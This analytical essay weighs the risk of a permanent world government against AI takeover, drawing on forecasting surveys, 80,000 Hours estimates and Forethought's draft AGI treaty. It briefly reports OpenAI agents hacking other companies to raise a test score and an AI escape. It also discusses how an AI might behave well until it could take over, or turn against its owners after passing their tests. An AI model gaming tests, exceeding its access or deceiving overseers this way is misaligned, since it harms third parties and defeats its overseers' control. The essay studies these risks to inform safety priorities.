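| Author and date | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 2008 | A totalitarian world government emerges and lasts at least 1,000 years | Emerges within 1,000 years | 5% |
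| Caplan, 2008 | The same, if the number of countries does not fall | Same | 0.1% |
| Caplan, 2008 | The same, if the number of countries falls to one | Same | 25% |
| Caplan, 2008 | The same, if genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate and parents decide how to use it | Same | 3% |
| Caplan, 2008 | The same, if governments heavily regulate that screening | Same | 10% |
| 80,000 Hours, 2024, original | A totalitarian state uses AI to keep power forever | No fixed limit | 0.003% |
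| 80,000 Hours, 2024, revised | A leader or group gains a decisive advantage and entrenches its rule | Roughly a century | 0.3% |

Caplan's figures limit the probability he can assign to the world uniting. If *u* is the chance that the number of countries falls to one, that case contributes 0.25*u* to his total of 5%, so *u* can be at most 20%. It must be lower if a partial merger, say into five superstates, also carries some risk. If *u* were 10%, complete unification would contribute 2.5 percentage points, and the other cases would have to account for the remaining 2.5.

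The 25% estimate includes worlds in which the tyranny came first, since a totalitarian state that conquered every other country would reduce the number of countries to one. The gap between 0.1% and 25% therefore does not show that uniting the world would make tyranny 250 times as likely. A peaceful union of democracies might be considerably safer than 25% suggests.

A 5% chance over ten centuries is about 0.5% per century if the risk is spread evenly (1 − 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.51%), but it is unlikely to be. If the world unites as slowly as Taagepera and Nemčok project, most of the risk lies in the later centuries, though a large part could fall in this century if control of AI makes world rule possible.

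The revised 80,000 Hours calculation multiplies three probabilities:

1. There is a 25% chance that future technologies, particularly AI, make it technically possible for a ruler to entrench their power.
2. If it is possible, there is a 25% chance that a leader or group tries.
3. If someone tries, there is a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

The product is 0.31%, or about 1 in 320. The figure for success is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. The organization describes all three numbers as very uncertain.

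Doubling any one of the three probabilities doubles the result. The first two look low if the arguments in *AGI and Lock-in* are right and if rulers remain as ambitious as they have been. Raising both to 90% would bring the total to about 4%. The chance of success is more uncertain in both directions, because no regime has attempted this with the technology in question. With the first two left at 25%, a 50% chance of success would bring the total to about 3%, and a 0.5% chance would bring it to 0.03%.

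### Why one estimate rose a hundredfold

Benjamin Hilton wrote the first version of the profile for 80,000 Hours in September 2022, without a calculation. Stephen Clare's replacement appeared in 2024. The newsletter announcing it that August, 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), put the chance of stable totalitarianism at "much less than 1%". In the article, Clare originally multiplied a 10% chance that an AI system gives whoever controls it a decisive advantage, a 3% chance that its first owner is or becomes a totalitarian state, and a 1% chance that this state entrenches its rule forever. The result was 0.003%, which he rounded to 1 in 30,000.

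Several readers thought the 1% figure was far too low. One asked what justified it, and whether a lasting tyranny had to begin with a decisive edge in AI or could start as a democracy or a company instead. By October, 80,000 Hours had updated the article in response to feedback.

All three numbers rose, by factors of 2.5, about 8 and 5, making the result about 100 times as high. Their meanings also changed. The original calculation required a totalitarian state to own the decisive AI, whereas the revision requires only that some leader or group, such as an elected president or the head of a company, try to entrench its rule. The revision also moved the decisive advantage from the first step to the last, so an ambitious ruler could begin without one. The new calculation therefore covers more routes to lasting tyranny and gives them a higher chance of success. Neither change came from new measurements,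 and a hundredfold revision within a few months is a good indication that the evidence does little to constrain these numbers.

### Control over part of the world

David Althaus, who has written about the long-term risks from malevolent leaders, was among those who objected to the figure of 1 in 30,000. He agrees that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or even most of humanity's future. But he thinks there is perhaps more than a 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a significant part of it and cause enormous suffering indefinitely.

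Clare argued that other countries would have strong reasons to stop a rising totalitarian superpower. Althaus replies that autocracies often help one another. Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy and Imperial Japan did so, and he sees a looser alliance today among Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. Autocracies produce perhaps 20 to 25% of world output, and a naive extrapolation would give them a similar share of the future. The world could stay divided between autocracies and democracies if defense is easier than attack, or if democracies are unwilling to accept the losses from intervening.

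Althaus also worries that fanatics with advanced AI would keep their beliefs despite contrary evidence. They might regard changing their minds as the greatest possible evil and tell their AI to make the world fit their beliefs instead. Some might want their enemies to suffer. In a pilot survey he ran, 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish sinners. Agreeing with a survey question is very different from being willing to build a hell, but a ruler with enough power would not need many people to agree.

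Another reader answered that today's autocracies share no ideology and would probably drift apart if the United States stopped opposing them, as the victors of the Second World War did after defeating Germany. Althaus thinks a common hatred of liberal democracy could hold them together as long as democracies remain influential. A bigger weakness of his extrapolation, which he partly acknowledges, is that it assumes these regimes will not reform, although many are far from totalitarian and all have freer neighbors. Caplan argues that comparisons with such neighbors wore down the Soviet Union.

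Even so, partial control matters to the total risk. If the loss is proportional to control, a 1% chance that a regime controls a fifth of the future means an expected loss of 0.2% of it, close to the expected loss from a 0.3% chance of ruling everything. 80,000 Hours also thinks a totalitarian government entrenched in one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Such a country would not be a world government, so a low estimate of the probability of world government omits much of the danger from lasting tyranny.

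### Recent estimates of the risk from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) between May 19 and June 10, 2026. It asked how likely it is that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the estimates rise to 5% and 10%.

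These forecasts cover a somewhat different set of events from AI takeover. They would include a terrorist using an obedient AI to spread a disease, but not an AI taking control without killing many people.

The panel may also have underestimated how soon AI will become very capable. In a survey that ended on May 11, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours by May 8. That result and the acceleration METR later measured at Anthropic are reasons to give the forecasts for rapid progress more weight than those for slow progress.

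*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which one panel of 272 experts rated both misaligned AI and concentrated power on the same scale. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and between rounds the experts saw each other's anonymous answers and reasoning. They estimated that if organizations and governments took no new measures, misaligned AI would have about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years and "power centralization" an 18% chance. With practical, cost-effective measures, the estimates fell to 9% and 11%.

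The study is reasonable evidence that experts take concentrated power about as seriously as misalignment over the next few years, but very weak evidence about a permanent world government. In the study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable harm to something intangible, such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". A million deaths would not end human control of the world, and a company could cause $100 billion in losses without governing anyone. The experts' definition of power centralization also included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits.

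Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Their experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so somewhat different groups rated misalignment and power centralization. Both were among the risks the experts disagreed about most, since neither has a historical record on which to base an estimate.

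People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The organizers had invited people who already considered such risks important. The attendees disagreed about what disempowerment meant, and some would not count a future in which AIs made the decisions but human values survived.

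Estimates of takeover itself are less common. In an online discussion of the summit survey, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He broadly agrees with Greenblatt, who guesses that extinction would follow in about a quarter of cases. Together, these figures imply about a 9% chance of a takeover within ten years that leads to extinction. A reader who compared Shlegeris's takeover estimate with someone else's extinction estimate could think the two people disagreed about AI when they had only answered different questions.

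### Older estimates and how surveys distort them

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the largest of the older surveys. In one version of its question, the group asked for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no time limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered that version. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

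Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the survey for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction at all. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that four different questions about outcomes of this kind produced similar answers, with a median of 5% for three and 10% for the fourth. The result therefore doesn't depend on the wording of one question, but all four drew attention to something like extinction, so they could all have biased the answers in the same direction.

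Wording matters elsewhere in the same survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for machines outperforming people differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about "full automation of labor" or about doing most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

The choice of respondents can matter even more. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organizers asked the audience a similar question, and the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. A comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results* similarly notes that three earlier anonymous surveys, including one from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, produced much lower figures than the survey in that post.

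*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists prominent individuals' estimates of AI risk, which range from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of these estimates are for extinction, some for any existential catastrophe, and others for permanent disempowerment. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25%, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That could include a dictatorship run with obedient AI, so his figure may include some of the risk of world government.

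The table lists the main estimates, newest first. The 2022 figure comes from a forecasting tournament that Saeri and colleagues cite.

| Who and when | Event | Period | Estimate | Treatment of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Counts sudden or gradual takeover only if it kills enough people within five years |
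| Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takeover | Ten years | About 35% | Counts takeover with or without extinction |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | By 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% | Counts both sudden and gradual loss of control |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Catastrophe from misaligned AI | Five years | About 17%, or 9% with practical measures | Counts many disasters much smaller than takeover |
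| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Counts both sudden and gradual loss of control |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% | Excludes takeover that leaves people alive |

If rapid progress is likely, 5 to 25% is a reasonable range for the risk of permanently losing control to AI this century. This range is a judgment based on surveys with different questions, and many informed people would put the risk well outside it. The 80,000 Hours estimate for lasting totalitarianism is 0.3%, which is about 17 to 80 times smaller. Setting the probability of each of the first two steps in that estimate to 90% would raise it to 4%, close to the low end of the range for AI.

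### Gradual disempowerment

AI could also take control gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, culture and governments serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work and thought. That dependence keeps them from neglecting people too badly for long. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken.

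This can happen without any AI planning it. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that lets AI make faster decisions. Governments come to depend on AI companies for taxes, as in Hadshar's account. The companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the process. In a mild version, people remain comfortable but have almost no say in what happens. In a more extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford to live.

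Kulveit and colleagues give no probability for their scenario. The weakest step in their argument is that people who lose their economic usefulness would also lose political power. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. But the younger workers whom pensioners depend on often love them and expect to grow old themselves. A population that depended entirely on AI systems would have no such protection unless people had built it into those systems.

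How this process affects the comparison depends on who ends up making the decisions. If AI systems make them and pursue goals nobody intended, the result is a slow form of AI takeover. If a few human owners keep control of the AI, the result is a concentration of power that could lead to a world government. Since competition drives the process, it could also happen in many separate countries at once. A world government might be able to stop it by limiting that competition, but people would find it much harder to remove a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

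### Hanson's reasons for doubting a sudden takeover

Hanson is much less worried about AI takeover than about world government, although he expects AI to transform the economy. In 2023 he said that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, will start doubling every few months or faster within the next few centuries, most likely because of AI. But he expects many organizations to share in the growth, as they did in the industrial era.

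Owners already have trouble controlling their organizations. Managers take some of the benefits for themselves, and political leaders sometimes seize whole countries. Hanson thinks that AI ventures might be two or four times as costly to control, but that people could afford this in a much richer world. Some AI ventures would escape their owners, much as some countries have coups. If each venture were a small part of the economy, humanity as a whole would still do well.

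A sudden takeover, by contrast, requires one small venture to find an innovation so powerful that the venture soon outgrows the rest of the world combined, and to keep every rival from using it. The venture's AI has to manage a vast and rapidly growing system, act on plans of its own, and turn against its owners after passing their tests. Hanson accepts that this is possible but finds it far outside historical experience. Even farming and industry spread through large regions together, and he expects the next transition to take about a decade, long enough for ordinary testing to reveal most problems.

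Hanson's expectation that no single venture will leave everyone behind has held up better than the rest of his argument. The leading companies were still close together in late 2026, at least in their public models. He also argued in 2023 that chatbots were especially unlike the self-improving agents that people feared, but companies now use AI agents for much of their research. The escape that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 also suggests that testing can reveal a problem without containing it.

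Caplan was also more relaxed about AI. In the 2008 Econlib post that singled out nuclear war, he doubted that AI threatened his readers' lives more than air travel did. He had never lost a night's sleep over world totalitarianism either. But he was writing about the risk to people then alive, and a danger spread over a thousand years could be serious for humanity while adding little risk to any one lifetime. His view of AI also predates almost all the developments that now make people worry about it.

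One of Hanson's readers accused him of inconsistency. Hanson fears that a highly competent world government with badly chosen goals might lead humanity to extinction. The reader argued that a superintelligent AI should be an equally plausible cause, since it would presumably be highly competent too and might set up equally effective institutions to pursue equally bad goals. Hanson replied that he separates risks that all of humanity's descendants pose from risks specific to AI, and that few risks are specific to AI.

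This reply makes sense as a claim about what causes the danger, but it does not reduce the danger from AI. The probability of AI takeover covers every way it could happen, including ways that could also happen with human rulers. Hanson has a stronger argument in his claim that AI ventures will remain small and numerous, since they could check one another, while a world government would have no equals to check it. This difference would last as long as no AI venture, or group of AI systems acting together, came to dominate the others.

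Hanson's doubts about sudden takeover count equally against the possibility that an AI project's owners could come to rule the world, but not against the slower route to world government, in which cultures merge and states grow. He also observes that leaders of large organizations are hard to control, especially for people far from the center, which gives some reason to doubt that a world government would keep pursuing any goal for very long.

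### Adding up the risks over many centuries

World government looks more important over a longer period. Suppose that AI takeover has a 10% chance of happening this century and none afterward. Suppose also that a permanent totalitarian world government has no chance of forming this century and a 0.5% chance in every later one, and that either event prevents the other. The chance that such a government forms within *n* centuries after this one is then

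0.9 × (1 − 0.995ⁿ).

The 0.9 is the chance that AI does not take over first. The total risk of permanent world government reaches about 4.4% after ten further centuries, 9.8% after 23, and 10.2% after 24, when it slightly exceeds the risk of AI takeover. The next table shows how long it takes to exceed that risk under other assumptions.

| Risk of AI takeover this century | World government at 0.1% per century | At 0.5% per century | At 1% per century |
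|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55 centuries | 11 centuries | 6 centuries |
| 10% | 118 centuries | 24 centuries | 12 centuries |
| 25% | 406 centuries | 81 centuries | 41 centuries |

If the probability of AI takeover is 50% or more, permanent world government can never become the likelier outcome, because at most a 50% chance remains for everything else. If the probability is lower, world government always becomes likelier eventually in the calculation, but only because the calculation assumes that the risk of world government never goes away. Several changes to the assumptions would alter this result.

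The risk from AI might continue too if people keep building new systems, since each generation could fail in a new way. If AI takeover had even a 0.5% chance in every later century, the cumulative probability of permanent world government would never reach that of AI takeover.

Other events could also rule out a permanent world government. Free settlement of other stars would put some people beyond the reach of any government on Earth, and a pandemic or nuclear war might leave nobody to govern. If such events had a combined chance of more than about 4% per century, the total chance of a permanent world government would stay below 10% however long one waited. Hanson expects starships to become cheap over the coming millennia, which is roughly the timescale of the calculation.

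The 0.5% figure also comes from Caplan's estimate, which counts any totalitarian world government that lasts a thousand years. If only one in ten of those regimes were permanent, the rate would be 0.05% per century, and the cumulative risk would take 236 centuries to exceed a 10% risk from AI. The rest might be what Ord calls dark ages.

The rate could instead be higher. The technology to entrench a regime will probably remain available once someone has developed it. Setting the first step of the 80,000 Hours calculation to 100% gives 1.25% per century. At that rate, the cumulative risk of world government would exceed a 10% risk from AI within ten centuries. But 80,000 Hours intended its other two figures for a single century, and it is unknown whether they would stay the same in later ones.

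### When the same event causes both

The calculation also treats the two risks as having separate causes, but a single AI project that pulled far ahead of everyone else could lead to either one. Suppose there is a 30% chance of such a lead this century and, if it happens, a one-in-three chance that the AI escapes human control. Suppose also that if the AI stays obedient, there is a 10% chance that the people in charge use it to set up a permanent totalitarian world government. AI takeover then has a 10% chance and world government a 2% chance.

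Evidence that such a lead is likely raises both figures. If the lead became certain, they would be about 33% and 7%.

Better alignment would make AI takeover less likely but permanent world government more likely. If researchers halved the chance that the AI escapes control, the risk of AI takeover would fall from 10% to 5%, while the risk of world government would rise from 2% to 2.5%. The combined risk would still fall from 12% to 7.5%, so the improvement would be well worth having unless world government was far worse than AI takeover.

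Whether the two outcomes exclude each other matters much less at these probabilities. If the risks were independent, both would occur in only 0.2% of cases, and the chance of at least one would be 11.8% instead of 12%. The outcomes also don't exclude each other completely, because a human dictatorship could later lose control of its own AI. A forecaster might count that as a world government, an AI takeover or both. Surveys about "permanent disempowerment" have a similar problem, since most people would also be powerless under a human dictator with obedient AI.

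Advanced AI might also remove the many later chances for a permanent world government to form, on which the argument for its likelihood depends. If AGI lets institutions preserve themselves as well as *AGI and Lock-in* suggests, whatever order exists soon after AGI arrives could last, whether that is one tyranny or many free states. Most of the risk of permanent world government would then fall in the same few decades as the risk of AI takeover. Nearly all the estimates for that period give AI takeover a much higher probability.

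## Whether it deserves attention now

A less likely danger can deserve more effort than a more likely one if it would be much worse, or if very few people are working on it and more people could help. Severity is a weak reason to prioritize permanent world government, and neglect is a stronger one.

### Whether human rule would be worse than AI rule

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson leans toward thinking that an AI taking over the world would be less bad than a person or small group using AI to do so. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers reward AI for being honest, patient and kind, and can monitor it far more closely than a society can monitor its members. Davidson thinks today's models already meet human moral standards better than most people do.

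The comparison has to be between the AIs and the people who would actually seize power, and both are probably worse than average. If an AI took over, its training would have failed in at least one respect. Davidson suggests that developers might fail to make an AI accept human control but still give it fairly good values. People willing to seize the world are likely to be ruthless, and some would be vengeful or sadistic, while an AI with strange goals would have little reason to torture anyone.

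Davidson also gives a strong reason for doubt. Future AI systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward them for getting results, with little training in kindness. If such a system took over, it might fill the future with things that have almost no value to people. The OpenAI agents that hacked into other companies in July 2026 to raise a test score resemble such a system more than the kind and honest assistant Davidson describes.

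In the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, several readers said the comparison depends on how hard alignment is. An AI that planned to take over would behave well until it could succeed, so good behavior in training is weak evidence about its goals. Others thought an AI was much more likely to cause extinction, because hardly anyone wants everyone else dead, while many possible AI goals would leave no room for people. One reader answered that a dictator who no longer needed workers or soldiers might replace most people with AI companions. Another replied that survivors could at least hope for a better government one day.

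That hope counts for less here, because recovery from a permanent government is impossible by definition. Davidson's argument also applies only to rulers who seized power. The leaders of a world government formed by treaty would not have been selected for ruthlessness in the same way, although a ruthless person could take control of it later.

Rulers with nothing to fear might become milder. Hadshar notes that dictators censor and torture partly to protect themselves, and that AI could make even powerless people rich. One reader of *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar's announcement of the 80,000 Hours article on extreme power concentration, expects a ruler's selfish wants to use so little of a galaxy's resources that even weak altruism would decide what happened to the rest. MacAskill is less hopeful. In February 2026 he told 80,000 Hours interviewer Wiblin that past absolute rulers include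 Stalin, Hitler and Mao, and that people with total power are less likely to examine their values because they have no equals to argue with.

Given these arguments, it is reasonable to treat a cruel permanent government as about as bad as AI takeover, or somewhat worse, but that is not enough to offset the difference in probability. If AI takeover has a 10% chance and lasting totalitarian rule a 0.3% chance, totalitarian rule would have to be about 33 times as bad to cause the same expected loss. Even if AI takeover destroyed only a tenth of the future's value, a government that wasted all of it would be only ten times as bad. To be 33 times as bad, a government would have to create a future in which suffering far outweighed anything good. Hanson's mild government, which only keeps people on Earth, would be far less bad than that.

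### Who works on it

80,000 Hours found nobody who worked only on stable totalitarianism. It estimated that think tanks and research institutes spend between $10 million and $100 million a year on somewhat related work, mainly defending democracy. Part of NATO countries' nearly $1.2 trillion in military spending in 2023 might count too, since those countries would resist a totalitarian superpower. But 80,000 Hours thinks hardly any of these institutions are considering how a technological breakthrough could bring back large-scale conquest and make the conqueror's rule permanent. It still ranked the problem below its top priorities, because lasting totalitarianism would require several unlikely steps and because it knew of fewer good ways to help.

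In June 2025 the organization replaced that entry with one on AI-enabled power grabs, near the top of its list. According to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), it wanted to focus on the most urgent scenarios and to include small groups whose rule would be dangerous without being totalitarian. It said that working on power grabs might be more important than working on AI takeover because so few people were doing it, but that the problem might also add little once people had dealt with the others. In 2026 80,000 Hours lists "extreme power concentration" second among its core problems, after power-seeking AI. A world government that grew slowly out of treaties or conquest has no separate entry.

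Hadshar knows of a few dozen people who work on AI-enabled power concentration, and fewer who do so full time. As of September 2025, the only public grant program Hadshar knew of in this area was worth $4 million. About 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, according to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*.

This difference could cancel out the difference in probability. Suppose each doubling of the workforce removes the same share of a risk, and the two risks are equally bad and equally easy to reduce. The value of one more worker is then proportional to the risk divided by the number of people already working on it. A 10% risk with 1,000 people and a 0.3% risk with 30 people give the same result. The few dozen people also work on many kinds of concentrated power besides permanent totalitarian rule, and the total risk is presumably higher than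 0.3%. That strengthens the case for joining them, but it is a case for working on concentrated power in general. A grantmaker who commented on Hadshar's announcement considered the risk at least as great as that of AI takeover and hoped ten times as many people would be working on it by 2027.

### Whether more work would help

Totalitarian states have fallen through war, resistance and failed successions, which few people can influence. Hadshar is more optimistic about preventing AI-enabled concentration of power, because most powerful people would also lose if one small group gained control of everything. But they would have to notice in time, and anyone who did gain power could remove the safeguards.

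Work on the problem can also backfire. A detailed account of how to seize power with AI could help someone who wants to do it. If several factions believe that the others are planning a power grab, each has a reason to move first. Hadshar therefore advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, and prefers projects that a power-seeker would find hard to misuse, such as audits of AI systems.

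### Waiting or acting now

The case for waiting is strong if the world unites as slowly as Taagepera and Nemčok project. Their earliest date is around 3700, about as far from the present as the late Roman Empire. A Roman official could have done nothing useful to prevent nuclear war. People a thousand years from now will know whether states are still merging, how well futarchy works and how much a starship costs. They will also know more about what a good world order would look like, which is why MacAskill opposes locking in today's best guesses.

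Waiting makes sense only if later generations will still be able to choose. Institutions set up in an emergency can last long after the circumstances that produced them. The five countries that gained permanent seats on the UN Security Council in 1945 still hold them, and each can veto any attempt to change that. A body set up to control AI might be even harder to reform if it could use AI to preserve itself. 80,000 Hours argues that AI is advancing too quickly for people to wait and see, even if they are unsure how dangerous it is.

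The two routes to world government therefore call for different responses. There is little reason to campaign now against a union of states that may be centuries away. The rules for controlling advanced AI deserve attention now because governments and companies are already debating them in response to the 2026 proposals to slow its development. Even a one-in-ten chance that the first such rules become permanent would justify writing them with considerable care.

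### Safeguards for an AGI project

As safeguards for a project that might become a world government, Forethought recommends that a coalition of democracies run it under a temporary agreement, with fixed and weighted votes, and that countries outside the coalition receive benefits and guarantees. When Wiblin asked how the idea fits with Forethought's warnings about concentrated power, MacAskill acknowledged "a huge tension". He defended a coalition mainly as an improvement on a project run by the United States alone.

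Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns these recommendations into a draft treaty. Forethought tentatively considers an international project the best feasible way to manage the transition to superintelligence, but it is not confident, partly because such a project could concentrate power. Under the draft, the founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries that are essential for making chips: the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. These nine countries have less than a tenth of the world's people. Forethought regrets this but doubts that the United States would join a global democracy. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most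 likely to join, the figure was 31%.

Even 31% is a lot of people. A founding member could also become authoritarian after joining, so the coalition would need a way to suspend it. The United States would be the hardest member to suspend because it would have 52% of the votes.

Fixing each country's votes would prevent it from gaining power by rapidly increasing its population, which digital citizens or artificial wombs might make possible. Weighting those votes by today's populations would prevent small countries from having far more power per person than large ones, but Forethought acknowledges that the weights could become very unfair later.

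Under the proposal, the United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would have 15% between them, so all nine together would have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision.

Under this arrangement, the United States could end up with slightly more than two-thirds of the votes. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares but could not vote. If they bought the full 23% and the treaty counted only the votes that countries held, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes. The only remaining check on it would be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree, which the draft treaty's section on voting leaves out.

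Physical safeguards would support the voting rules. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down its data centers. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among these countries, so that none could use them alone. But a model normally has to be decrypted to run, and whoever controls the data center might copy it then unless the chips prevented this. A government that already had a superintelligent AI might also find a way to disable the switches.

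Countries outside the project would receive a share of its profits, access to some of its AI and a promise that it would not violate their sovereignty, if they did not train the most powerful models themselves. This should give them less reason to steal the model weights or attack the data centers. Payments could start early, which would make that part of the offer believable. The promise about sovereignty is much less believable, because it would matter most once the project had become strong enough to break it.

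### Intelsat and the fixed term

Forethought bases its temporary agreement on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says that the United States had the technology to build the system alone but chose to share it. The United States wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, and imposing a system on others would have been poor propaganda.

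The Americans negotiated with a small group of allies and left the hardest questions for later so that they could reach a deal quickly. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

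In return, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. Those talks began in 1969. The resulting treaty, INTELSAT (1971), opened for signature on August 20, 1971, seven years after governments signed the interim agreement, and took effect in 1973. It limited the United States to 40% of the votes, took management of the system away from an American company, and set out a procedure for countries to create separate satellite systems.

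Intelsat shows that a dominant country can agree to a temporary majority and then give it up. But the United States expected its technological lead to shrink anyway, and it cared most about early choices, such as which type of satellite to use. It also needed other countries to reserve radio frequencies and allow ground stations on their territory. In an AGI project, its lead might instead grow while it held the majority, and it might need its partners less once it had enough chips. Forethought acknowledges that a growing lead would make the United States less willing to agree to such a deal.

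The draft treaty requires a permanent agreement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI led to superintelligence within months, five years would be far too long, because the other members would be negotiating with a country they could no longer pressure. An earlier deadline, perhaps when AI could do most AI research, would preserve more of their bargaining power. But negotiators would then know less about the world they were designing rules for, and the main reason for a temporary agreement is to give them time to learn.

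The treaty should also specify what happens if the talks fail. If the temporary rules continue, the country they favor has a reason to stall. Automatically cutting that country's votes would remove that reason, as long as the other members could still enforce the cut.

Intelsat eventually faced competition from regional satellites and undersea cables, and its members privatized it in 2001. Members of the proposed AGI project would ban the most advanced AI training outside the project, so no rival could make it obsolete in the same way.

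### Exit, defense and space

A right to leave could protect people from a world government formed by any route, but a written right does little for people who lack the means to use it. The Soviet constitution allowed every republic to secede, yet none could safely try until the central government was weakening. A world federation would protect this right better if its members kept their own police, taxes and computing power. It could also let a region leave the political union but stay subject to inspections for weapons of mass destruction and dangerous AI. The inspectors would keep some power over people who had left, and might try to extend it.

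New technology could help people resist a tyranny. 80,000 Hours discusses the technologist Vitalik Buterin's proposal to speed up inventions that help defenders more than attackers, such as encryption, better cybersecurity, tools for detecting misinformation, and protective equipment against biological weapons. But many of these would also help tyrants. For example, a totalitarian state with excellent cybersecurity could stop other countries from disrupting a dangerous AI project within its borders, and technology that made free countries impossible to conquer might do the same for dictatorships.

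Settlements in space would be a better safeguard in the long run, because they could remain independent even if one government ruled Earth. But they would first have to become self-sufficient, which could take a very long time. A colony on Mars might also remain within reach of Earth's weapons.

Settling space early could make the problem worse. Hadshar warns that whoever leads in AI might reach space first, claim vast resources and, if those resources were easy to defend, hold them indefinitely. Settlement would spread power only if several independent groups took part. Agreements that prevent the first arrival from claiming everything may therefore be more urgent than the settlements.

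### Effects on the risk of AI takeover

Some of these safeguards would also help prevent AI takeover, but others would make AI harder to control.

| Safeguard | Likely effect on the risk of AI takeover | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for secret loyalties | Lower | They may also reveal an AI's own hidden goals |
| Strong security for model weights | Lower | Thieves could not run the AI without precautions |
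| Shared shutdown switches | Lower | Any founder could stop an AI that misbehaved, if it acted in time |
| Benefits and guarantees for outsiders | Lower | Other countries have less reason to rush their own AI |
| Control by a coalition | Uncertain | It could afford to pause, but might be slow or incompetent |
| Fixed and weighted votes | Neutral | They mainly divide power among countries |
| Fixed term | Neutral if renewed, higher if it lapses | A lapse could restart a race |
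| Right of exit | Higher unless inspections continue | A country that left could resume dangerous research |
| Defensive technology | Mixed | Cybersecurity helps, but encryption can hide AI training |
| Independent space settlements | Little effect at first, possibly higher later | Inspectors would have trouble reaching them |

The first four are worth pursuing whichever risk is greater. Audits and security look especially attractive because people can work on them now, without waiting for a treaty.

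The relative size of the two risks matters most when deciding whether to have a single AGI project. A project without competitors could slow down or pause when its AI seemed unsafe, but the people in charge would be much closer to ruling the world. Forethought would also have the project fund training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as they would otherwise be, to put it decisively ahead. That would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in exchange for more control over what happens next. Someone who thought AI takeover was thirty times as likely as permanent tyranny might accept this trade-off too, if convinced that the project would use its lead to slow down.

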